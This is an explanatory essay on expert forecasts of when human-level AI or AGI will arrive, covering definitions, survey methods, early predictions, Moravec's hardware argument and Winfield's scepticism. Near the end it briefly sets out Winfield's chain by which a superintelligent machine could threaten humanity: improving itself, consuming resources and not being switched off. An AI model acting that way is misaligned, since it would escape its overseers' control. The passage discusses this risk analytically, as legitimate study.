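# Is human-level AI decades or centuries away? Expert views on the timeline

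## What the forecasts are about: human-level AI, probabilities and dates

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do what a human mind can do. It is now more often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which most writers take to mean AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Experts disagree by more than a century about when it will come. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had already arrived, a claim the AGI Society examined in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, might arrive in 2027. By contrast, the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues)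 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every human job by 2116.

Some of that gap is real disagreement about how fast machines will improve. Some of it arises because people use the same name for different events, and because a single year quoted from a forecast leaves out most of what the forecaster believes.

### What counts as human-level

The philosophers Müller and Bostrom (2016) set the least demanding of the widely used targets in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, for which they polled four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that can do most jobs at least as well as a typical human. They coined the term because phrases such as "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" were already associated with particular camps. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical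 human was. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that it might have been better to specify "most", and to say whether they meant most professions or the professions that most working people do.

In 2016 a second team kept the term HLMI but defined it more strictly. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) says HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The team asked separately about full automation of labour, the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than a human worker. In later rounds the researchers told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anybody adopts it.

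Other forecasters leave out physical work. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote on the same page instead refers to "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a standard that a machine could fail to meet even if it outperformed 90% of professionals. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) defined AGI by mental abilities rather than jobs. Their AGI matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult on ten abilities, each worth 10% of a score. They gave GPT-4 27% and GPT-5 57%, with zero for GPT-5's ability to store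 new long-term memories. They use the term "Replacement AI" for a machine that makes human labour obsolete, including physical tasks.

| Target | Measured against | Share of work | Physical work counts | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, poll of 2012–13 | a typical human | most professions | yes | none |
| HLMI, surveys since 2016 | human workers | every task | yes | cheaper than people |
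| Full automation of labour | human workers | every occupation | yes | cheaper than people |
| AGI, expert panel of 2026 | the 90th-percentile professional | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | no | five times human cost |
| AGI, cognitive tests of 2025 | a well-educated adult | ten mental abilities, no jobs | no | none |

A harder target can't have an earlier date than an easier one it includes. Suppose that any machine able to do every task could also do most professions. Then the "most professions" machine must arrive first or at the same time, so its probability of having arrived by any given year is at least as high, and it reaches 50% no later. A target that covers every occupation is likely to be especially late, because it isn't met until the last occupation can be automated. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports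 a survey of people at three AI conferences in 2018 that asked about both easier and harder targets. The median respondent gave even odds of automating 90% of the tasks that people are paid to do within 25 years, and 99% within 50.

Not all the targets can be ranked by difficulty, though. The 2026 panel's AGI must beat strong professionals, where the 2012 machine need only equal typical ones, but it doesn't have to do physical work such as wiring a house or operating on a patient. Forecasters should therefore expect the 2026 target sooner if they think robotics is the hard part, and later if they think the hard part is getting from competent to excellent. The definition of AGI used by Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, is also hard to rank. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, calls it too strict because it includes general robotic skill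 and too lax because it requires neither long independent work nor new scientific insight.

Luke Muehlhauser, who studied the question in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, showed how many choices such a definition involves. His own version of HLMI requires a machine to do 95% of the occupations on the US government's list as well as the median worker, after six months of training or less and at up to 10,000 times the worker's cost. Someone interested in jobs might choose 70% of occupations at human cost, while someone worried about losing control of AI might pick only a few, such as AI research and computer security, and ignore cost. He also pointed out that by the time a machine reaches human level in the last of these occupations, it will probably be far beyond that level in many of the others.

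Differences in the target do not explain every difference in the dates. Doing every task and doing every occupation look like nearly the same achievement, yet the 2023 survey's forecasts for them were about 70 years apart, at 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues wrote that they did not know why. Insofar as the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the wording of the question changed people's answers. In the preprint of that paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested that respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have thought of adoption despite the instruction not to. Either way, quoting the 2116 date without the 2047 date would be misleading.

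Claims that AGI is already here suffer most from loose definitions. Huang made one earlier in 2026, and by AGI he meant an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. The AGI Society noted that neither man gave a definition or a test when Huang repeated the claim in September and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said of AGI "I do think we're there". In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested a similar claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks, against five families of definition. Only the family based purely on task performance supported it. He used evidence from 2024 and 2025 and did all the scoring himself, so the verdict on today's systems could differ,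 but the study shows how the same facts can support both "already here" and "decades away".

### How to read a date

A careful forecast is a curve that gives, for each future year, the probability that human-level AI will have arrived by then. The curve starts low and never falls. The median is the year in which it crosses 50%. The early and late tails are the probabilities assigned to years well before and well after the median.

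Suppose a forecaster in 2026 gives human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, 75% by 2100 and 90% by 2300. She can truthfully tell a journalist that it will take "decades", because she thinks it as likely as not to arrive within 34 years. She can also truthfully say "perhaps centuries", because she sees a 15% chance that it arrives between 2100 and 2300 and a 10% chance that it arrives later or never. The journalist could base either "Human-level AI by 2060, says expert" or "Human-level AI could take centuries, says expert" on the same forecast. She has not ruled out an early arrival either, since she has not said how she divides the first 50% among the years from 2027 to 2060.

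Her example also shows why forecasters quote medians. With each share of her probability at the middle of its period and the last tenth at the year 2400, her average date is about 2112. Moving that last tenth to the year 3000 raises the average to about 2172, while the median stays at 2060. Real polls show the same effect. In the 2012–13 poll, the median answer for a 50% chance was 2040 and the mean was 2081. The mean was later because, as Müller and Bostrom explain, nobody can answer earlier than the present but respondents could pick any year up to 5000.

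That poll also had a box marked "never", which 16.5% of respondents ticked for the 90% question and 4.1% for the 50% question. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that people will one day build such a machine must tick "never" for the 90% question, because her probability never reaches 90%. Whether the machine will ever be built is also a separate question from how soon, so a person can expect it eventually but not soon, or doubt that it will ever come but think it could come soon. The published averages leave out the "never" answers, which makes them a little earlier than respondents' actual opinions.

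A group forecast requires combining individual answers, and surveys do this in different ways. Müller and Bostrom took the median answer. Grace and colleagues asked each person for three pairs of years and probabilities, fitted a smooth curve through them, averaged everybody's curves and found the year in which the average crossed 50%. They asked some respondents for the year by which the chance reaches 50%, and others for the chance of arrival by a fixed year. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the second produces later dates. In the 2023 survey, the forecast wait for HLMI was 17 years with the first question and 34 with the second.

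Some forecasts are conditional, meaning they hold only if a stated assumption is true. The Forecasting Research Institute reported a median expert date of 2050 for AGI, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, all assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance. Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional median around 2057. This is only approximate because it treats the group's medians as if they belonged to one person. The forecast dates are for when most of the institute's panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it arrives.

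Respondents to the HLMI surveys had to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so anyone who expects a major war or a long halt to research would give a later date without that assumption.

Even a well-built curve leaves both each forecaster's own uncertainty and the disagreement between forecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that each accounted for roughly half of the total variation across all the questions put to the panel. Muehlhauser's own uncertainty was wide in 2016, when his 70% interval ran from 10 to 120 years.

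### Who counts as an expert

AI researchers know the technology and how it has progressed, but they are, as Grace and colleagues put it, "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". A researcher can publish for years on one kind of algorithm without forming a considered view of the whole field. Survey results also depend on which researchers reply. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, pointed out that only 29 of the 170 people in the 2012–13 poll came from its list of the hundred most-cited AI authors, while 72 had attended conferences on AGI. The AGI group also had the highest response rate, at 65% against 29% for the most-cited authors. People who have chosen to work on general intelligence are likely to think it achievable. Similarly, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with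 less uncertainty, than people at two broader AI conferences.

When Walsh asked roboticists about HLMI, their median was only four years later than that of the other AI experts, even though roboticists work on the physical jobs that several of the targets include and many AI researchers never touch. Researchers in either field may have grants and reputations that depend on the promise of their own approach, and a critic who has predicted disappointment for decades also has a reputation at stake.

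Professional and amateur forecasters are practised at turning vague opinion into probabilities. The best known are "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions in tournaments, mostly about political and economic events in the near future. 80,000 Hours points out that many forecasters know little about AI, that some of their forecasts about the growth of computing have already failed, and that skill at predicting next year's events may not carry over to something new and decades away. Those who do know AI well often took up the subject because they already thought it important, which is the same selection problem as at the AGI conferences.

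The leaders of AI companies see the next generation of systems first. According to the charity, they were also among the most accurate about recent progress, though still too optimistic. Their financial interests are the most obvious, since a near date helps to raise money and Nvidia sells the chips that AI development runs on. The definition of AGI can also be worth money. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft considered treating AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. These interests are a reason to ask for a target that outsiders can check, though they don't make the leaders wrong.

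Most famous people in AI make no specific predictions, and those who do seldom update them, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that tracks how individual forecasts change. Muehlhauser found that almost no forecaster explained the reasoning behind their date in enough detail for a critic to locate the point of disagreement. In conversation, he sometimes changed a person's mind about one part of the argument, but the date they gave rarely changed.

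## Early predictions and how they turned out, 1950 to 2007

The founders of AI made their best-known predictions between 1950 and 1970, and every date they gave has passed. People have since cited these failures as a reason to distrust forecasts of human-level AI. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of the predictions to their original sources. Some were as bold as people remember, but he thought later writers had exaggerated others.

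| Forecaster | Prediction | Date implied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950 | machines pass for human in 30% of conversations | 2000 | missed |
| Herbert Simon, 1957 | a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | a computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| I. J. Good, 1959 | "a really useful artificial brain" | 1972 to 1989 | missed |
| Herbert Simon, 1960 | machines can do "any work that a man can do" | 1980 | missed |
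| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | the problem of AI is "substantially solved" | "within a generation", so the 1990s | missed |
| I. J. Good, 1970 | a machine far surpasses the cleverest human | 1984 to 2004 | missed |

### What the founders expected, and why

Turing, a British mathematician, proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine tries to pass for the person. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) record in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* that he expected a 30% success rate by 2000. McCarthy (2007) wrote in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* that programs could understand language only within very limited subjects. He added that a rather dumb program easily fools some people, so results on the test depend partly on who is judging.

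Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, wrote in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which is 13 to 30 years. The forecast was conditional on somebody building the machine within a century, which he thought more likely than not. He also expected the machine to design a better one, setting off an "explosion" of progress. In 1962 he argued that the main difficulty was matching the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, he thought, building a machine as capable as a human baby would mostly take more money, and matching the baby Newton would take only a little more. He guessed 1978, at a cost of roughly $50 million to $5 billion. By 1970 his central date was 1994, 16 years later than his 1962 guess.

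Writers often date Simon's "within twenty years" to 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. He also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. That doubt seems only partly justified. Simon made separate claims about what machines could do "technologically" and how work would be divided "economically". The technological claim is as broad as it is reputed to be, and people can keep a comparative advantage in some jobs even when machines can do all of them.

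The evidence for Minsky's most extreme prediction is much weaker. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and another researcher who had helped the reporter said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary. The article also got Alan Turing's name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Minsky's statements under his own name were vaguer. In 1961, aged 33, he wrote that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", but none had when he died in 2016.

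These men had little to extrapolate from. Within a few years, researchers had written the first programs that played games and proved theorems, and many of them believed that the principles behind great chess would also underlie all other intelligent behaviour. Some also thought psychologists would soon work out how people think, which would give programmers something to copy. Chess turned out to be a poor guide. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second but could do almost nothing except play chess.

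### The doubters, and two losses of funding

Most early AI publications gave no dates, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptical researchers had less reason than optimists to write about the question. A few sceptics wrote about it anyway. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer, whose individual components had no simple job that anybody could describe. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". At the 1961 discussion, Minsky bet that the IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, would eventually read handwriting faster than a human. John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, asked him, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?"

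The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantial criticism in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He argued that human intelligence depends heavily on intuition and a feel for context, which people can't write down as the explicit rules that programs of the time followed. McCarthy later summarised Dreyfus as saying that AI is impossible. Muehlhauser thought Dreyfus usually made a narrower claim, that a digital computer programmed with the methods of the 1960s couldn't have these abilities. Dreyfus was largely right on that reading, but nobody can tell from his objection how long it will take to find better methods.

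Programs that worked on simplified problems failed on larger ones. One reason was the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten options at each step, a five-step problem has 100,000 possible sequences and a ten-step problem has 10 billion, so a search method that solves the five-step problem may be useless on the ten-step one.

Disappointing results led funders to cut their support. In 1966 an advisory committee reported that nobody had produced machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks had severe limits, and funding for that approach almost disappeared. In 1973 a critical review by James Lighthill led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. The US military's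 research agency, DARPA, cut its spending at about the same time. Historians often call this the first "AI winter", though Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, remembered the decade from 1975 as a boom.

That boom came from expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists to one narrow job. Spending on AI grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. McCarthy described how limited such a program could be. MYCIN, from 1974, diagnosed blood infections better than practising doctors if its users respected its limits, but it had no concept of a patient, a hospital, death or events happening over time. Expert systems disappointed their buyers when a job needed more than their rules covered. Companies went bankrupt, and a second winter followed in the late 1980s and 1990s. Muehlhauser thinks this second wave of optimism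 was about selling narrow programs and had little to do with human-level AI. If he is right, hardly anyone was forecasting human-level AI at the time, so the collapse is weak evidence about such forecasts.

Opinion was already widely spread by 1972, when Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, a page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, counts 63 respondents and gives a median of 50 years. It also notes that Michie apparently offered no choice between 20 and 50 years. The share who said 50 years or more was therefore about three-quarters if the middle group chose "50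 years", but only 42% if they meant some time between 20 and 50.

On either reading, a large majority rejected the dates that Simon and Minsky had made famous. Only two of the ten later surveys that AI Impacts collected had a later median. We can't tell from the poll what the same people would have said in 1960, before the setbacks, and Michie doesn't seem to have asked how confident they were. The 42% were right that human-level AI would not arrive by 2022.

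### The hardware argument

After the early 1970s, almost nobody published a date for human-level AI. Muehlhauser knew of only three such predictions between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three projected when growing computing power would match an estimate of the brain's.

Moravec (1998) set out the calculation in full in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and roboticists had written programs that did a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points in an image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions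 per second). The brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS.

The largest supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, so nobody would use one to do the work of a single person. Moravec thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. Extending this trend, he expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

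He gave critics a simplified version of the arithmetic, in which an ordinary computer starts at 100 MIPS and has to become a million times faster. That takes about 20 doublings, so the hardware would be ready in 20 years if speed doubles every year, 30 years if it doubles every 18 months, and 40 years if it doubles every two years.

Errors about the brain change the date less. Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist who commented on the paper, doubted that the retina was a fair sample of the brain. He counted signals between groups of nerve cells and reached a figure 100 times higher. A hundredfold error would delay the date by fewer than seven doublings of computer power, or 7 to 13 years.

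Moravec revised his forecast several times. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in 1974 he put the brain at a trillion operations a second and thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo moon programme could reach that in ten years. By the end of the decade his estimate was 20 years, with the kind of spending that went into weapons laboratories. Neither level of funding was provided. In the 1980s he raised the figure to 10 trillion operations a second and predicted a date of 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it to 100 trillion, but his date hardly changed, to about 2030, because the price of computing had fallen faster than he expected. Grace (2015) reports that in 2009 he said it would take another 20 or 30 years, though she thought recent hardware prices still fitted his earlier forecast.

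In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil pointed out that many measures of computing, such as the number of transistors on a chip and the capacity of hard drives, had grown exponentially. He argued that AI would follow a similar curve. He has consistently predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029.

Both men also had to assume that the right programs would soon follow once there was enough computation. Without that assumption, their calculations predict only when the hardware will be ready. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters who reasoned this way often left the assumption out. They distinguished "grind", where enough work and money bring a fairly predictable result, from "insight", where somebody must have a new idea. For example, people can estimate roughly when a video game will be finished, but mathematicians seldom predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture.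 Alan Winfield, a British roboticist, and Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, later criticized the same gap in the argument, Allen in direct dispute with Kurzweil.

Moravec had some evidence for the premise. Chess programs and programs that read text or recognised speech had improved as their computers got faster. Meanwhile, AI as a whole had seemed stuck, which he attributed to most researchers' computers staying at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. On his account, the early forecasts failed because researchers were trying to match the human brain with computers less powerful than an insect's brain.

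The economist Robin Hanson questioned this evidence in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided chess and speech because they thought those problems needed fast machines. They had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, so there was no particular reason to expect progress on them to follow hardware. He also asked whether it would make sense, if computing power set the pace, to dismiss most researchers and give the rest supercomputers.

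Moravec replied with a small model. In it, 1,000 researchers on ordinary machines reach human-level AI in year 20. If funders dismiss all but ten of them and spend the savings on computers, the hardware is ready in year 14, but he didn't believe ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. This concedes an important part of Hanson's point, because it means the number of attempts matters as well as the speed of the machine. Moravec thought engineers could make enough attempts because evolution had produced intelligence in at most about 10^18 "survival experiments", counting every creature that failed, and engineers had already repeated much of that progress far faster. That makes success plausible in the long run, but he had no measure of how much progress was still needed.

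In his paper, he expected programs to learn most of what they contained from examples. This learning would take place on factory computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones inside the robots, and the manufacturer would then copy the result into every machine. Companies now build large language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text, in much this way.

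### McCarthy's five to five hundred years

Moravec mentioned that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at the idea of fully intelligent machines within decades and suggested "a few centuries" instead. His doctoral adviser John McCarthy, who founded Stanford University's AI laboratory, wrote in *From here to human-level AI* (2007) that it might take five years or five hundred. McCarthy had given a reporter the same range in 1977, when he said that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first.

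His reason was that human-level AI almost certainly requires new ideas, and nobody can predict when those will come. He saw common sense as the main gap. A program like MYCIN works with a fixed list of things that can matter, but a person pursuing a goal in ordinary life can't know in advance which facts will be relevant. Researchers had made progress on this kind of reasoning since the 1950s but had not come close to human ability.

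McCarthy disagreed with Moravec more sharply about hardware than about dates. He believed that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough, if people knew how to program them. When a machine needed enormous amounts of computation to match a person, as Deep Blue did at chess, he took this as a sign that its designers hadn't understood how to do the task efficiently. If he was right, forecasters can learn almost nothing about the date from the falling price of computing.

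McCarthy was sure that people would succeed, and in the same 2007 paper he was "inclined to bet on this 21st century", which suggests a median year before 2100. The five hundred years were the far end of his uncertainty, so he does not belong among those who expected a wait of centuries. He may have been more optimistic when he was young. Moravec recalled that McCarthy started the Stanford project in 1963 hoping to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years.

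### Ninety-five predictions compared

Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tried to judge past forecasts as a group. They collected 257 predictions about AI published since 1950, and 95 of these included a timeline. Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single year, using the middle of any range, or the year by which the forecaster gave a 50% chance of human-level AI if there was one. Forecasts commonly differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was 16 to 25 years from when the forecast was made, which accounted for 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert and 13 of the other 33.

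Armstrong and Sotala tested the popular explanation that forecasters predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions where they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. A second explanation is that 20 years is near enough to make the work seem important and far enough away that nobody will check the result during the forecaster's career. The cluster of predictions around 20 years fits this explanation, though Armstrong and Sotala called it weak evidence.

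They also gave a general reason to expect poor judgement. Psychologists who study expertise have found that experts do well when they repeat similar tasks and soon learn whether they were right. Forecasting the first human-level machine is a one-off task, and forecasters may wait a whole career for feedback. This argument doesn't depend on the 95 predictions, and it applies equally to experts who expect a wait of centuries.

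The paper's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions look just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for expertise. The two researchers had apparently misread a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", as opposed to a model or an argument, and they agreed that this was an error. Good, Kurzweil and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong then sorted the forecasters again, by occupation:

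| Group | Predicted 10 to 25 years | Predicted more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, although each is small. Researchers who worked specifically on general intelligence expected it soonest, as they did in later surveys.

Armstrong and Sotala also argued that recent predictions are probably unreliable because they resemble earlier ones that failed. AI Impacts found a flaw in this argument. If one person in 1990 had predicted human-level AI by 2010 and another had predicted it by 2060, only the first prediction could have failed by 2012. Failed forecasts are therefore mostly short-range ones, regardless of how good the other forecasts are.

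The group also removed duplicates and statements that weren't about general AI, and added a few missing predictions, as AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes. This left 65 predictions, with the median date still at 2030. All six from before 1980 expected AI within 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time if the early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones. This is some evidence that the founders were unusually hopeful, but the sample is very small. The dataset also covers only people who chose to publish a date, and AI Impacts estimated that such people name dates about a decade earlier than similar people do in surveys. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one writer's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

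Predictions do cluster at around 20 years ahead, but this doesn't prove that forecasters keep postponing the date. Most of the predictions were made within two decades of one another, so they can't show a pattern of postponement over sixty years. AI Impacts also pointed out that a reasonable person's forecast can stay the same number of years ahead as time passes. Someone who thinks a breakthrough has a 3% chance of happening in any given year, and who learns nothing new, will put the median about 23 years ahead in both 1980 and 2010.

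## Alan Winfield and Eric Horvitz on why the wait would be long, 2006 to 2026

Writers often quote Alan Winfield or Eric Horvitz to support the claim that human-level AI is very far off. Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, gave dates and argued for them. Horvitz, the chief scientific officer of Microsoft, has often explained why the problem is hard, but he doesn't seem to have published a date.

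In 2006 Winfield estimated that robots with the intelligence shown in the film *I, Robot* were unlikely before 2135. The film is set in 2035, so he thought it was at least a century too early. His view implies a median estimate later than 2135, perhaps much later. His target is harder than some of the surveys' targets, because the film's robots do physical work as well as think and talk.

### Computing power without a design

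Winfield thought Moravec and Kurzweil were measuring the wrong thing when they got their dates by extending the growth of computing power. In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence* (2019), he compared building human-level AI to building a cathedral. The builders need 150,000 tons of marble, but the marble is useless without a design and people with the skill and tools to carry it out. A robot as intelligent as a human will likewise need a great deal of computing power, but somebody has to work out what it should compute.

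Winfield gave several reasons why he thought the design was far off. People have different kinds of intelligence, including the emotional intelligence they use in making decisions and the ability to infer what others believe, so a machine that excels at IQ tests has only part of what it needs. Human intelligence also depends on having a body. Brains and bodies evolved together, and engineers don't know how to design them together. People who predict a human-level machine don't mean one as clever as a newborn baby, so the machine would need something like a childhood, and researchers had barely begun to study how to give a robot one. People can also learn something and apply it to a completely different problem, which Winfield called "an elusive goal" for robotics and AI. He didn't think the machine had to be conscious.

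Winfield's argument about childhood looks weak. He wrote that even if an inventor had already built a robot with the potential for human intelligence, it might not have time to grow up by 2029. But a program can learn from recorded material much faster than a child, who has to learn at the pace of the world around it. The program's owners can also copy what it has learned into any number of machines, as Moravec expected, so each machine doesn't have to start from the beginning as a child does. The argument about bodies is stronger, though it matters more for a robot that does housework than for a machine that writes reports.

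The cathedral comparison also leaves out that fast computers help researchers find better programs, whereas marble doesn't help an architect draw. Horvitz and Mitchell, in *Scientific Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), described how computing helped in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs improve through experience. Research there sped up in the late 1990s because cheaper computing, cheaper storage and the growth of online data let people build prototypes, run experiments and improve their algorithms. Computing power therefore contributes to the design, although Winfield was right that it isn't sufficient.

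Winfield expected human-level AI to require new theories, including a mathematical theory of intelligence. Working without one, he wrote, was rather like building particle accelerators without the Standard Model, the theory that describes the known particles. But physicists built their first accelerators around 1930 and completed the Standard Model in the 1970s, using what accelerators had shown them. People often build a machine before anyone can fully explain it, and neural networks may be another case. Horvitz (2024), in *A Moment in Time for AI*, observed that their capabilities were emerging faster than anyone's understanding of the underlying principles. If that is right, the lack of a theory makes it hard to predict when human-level AI will arrive, but doesn't show that it is far off.

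Winfield's claims about particular years were also less firm than they first appear. He argued that robots would not be smarter than humans by 2029, 2039 or 2049, but when he summed up, he said he could be confident about 15 years, the time from 2014, when a newspaper reported Kurzweil's prediction, to the predicted date of 2029. His reasons support "not soon" much better than they support any date. They give no basis for choosing 2049 over 2039 or 2079, and they don't explain why he had chosen 2135 in 2006.

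### Faster than light

Winfield's best-known comparison is with faster-than-light travel, and he used it for two purposes. One was to discuss danger. In the *Guardian* article *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein’s monster* (2014), Winfield rejected the fear that ever-cleverer machines would overwhelm humanity. In an extract published as *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis* (2014), he asked readers to imagine that somebody invents faster-than-light travel within the next hundred years, and then to imagine everything that could go wrong with it. By the end, they would want to stop all research on it and forget about climate change. He was arguing that a vivid description of a danger can make people forget to ask how likely it is.

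In the 2019 chapter, Winfield used the same comparison to describe how far away human-level AI was. He thought the gulf between the AI of the time and artificial general intelligence was as wide as that between current space flight and practical faster-than-light flight. He added that it might be even wider, because physicists had proposed several faster-than-light drives consistent with general relativity, while nobody had a theory of general intelligence.

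The comparison with faster-than-light travel is hard to accept as a measure of how far off human-level AI is. Nobody has observed anything carrying passengers faster than light, and it may be impossible. General intelligence already exists in billions of human brains, each running on about as much power as a light bulb. Engineers therefore know that a physical system can have it, and they can study working examples. This removes the doubt that makes faster-than-light travel seem so remote, though engineers still don't know how long it will take to build such a system.

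Not all of Winfield's reasons for being calm about the danger depend on a long wait. He listed five things that would have to happen before a superintelligent machine threatened humanity: people build a human-level machine, the machine comes to understand how it works, it improves itself, the improved machine starts consuming resources, by accident or from malice, and people fail to switch it off. Only the first concerns the date of human-level AI, so someone could accept his arguments about the others and still think it was ten years away. On the second, he argued that a machine as clever as most humans would not be clever enough to do this, since it would need to know everything its whole design team knew and then have ideas the team had missed. He also expected each gain in intelligence to be harder than the one before.

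### The energy needed to evolve a mind

A computer might get around the missing design by imitating natural selection, which produced human intelligence without understanding it. In artificial evolution, a program creates a population of candidate robots or AI systems, tests them, keeps the best, makes altered copies of those, and repeats the process for many generations. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested in 2010 that if people produced an AI this way, they could soon extend the process to produce a better one. In *Estimating the energy cost of evolution* (2014), Winfield asked how much energy artificial evolution would take if somebody already had the right algorithm.

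He began with natural evolution in a conference paper published the same year, *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*. His unit was the exajoule (EJ), or 10^18 joules. People used about 539 EJ of energy from all sources in 2010.

For an upper limit, he added up all the sunlight that living things had ever captured. Photosynthesis captures about 3,000 EJ a year, roughly half on land and half in the sea. Plants had spread across the land by about 390 million years ago, so he counted 3,000 EJ a year since then, which makes 1.17 × 10^12 EJ. For the 3 billion years before that, he counted only the sea's 1,500 EJ a year, which adds 4.5 × 10^12 EJ and brings the total to about 5.7 × 10^12 EJ.

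For a lower limit, he counted only the direct ancestors of humans, in seven stages from single-celled organisms to hominids. At each stage he estimated how much energy an individual used in a day, how long it took to reproduce and how many individuals were alive at once. These estimates gave him about 8,000 EJ, though he admitted that some of the population figures were guesses.

That total appears to be ten times too high. Winfield assumed a population of 1,000 hominids, each using 8,500 kilojoules a day, for 6 million years. That comes to about 19 EJ, but his table gives 186. His figures for the other six stages are too high by the same factor, so the mistake was probably in converting kilojoules to exajoules. His own assumptions give a lower limit of about 800 EJ.

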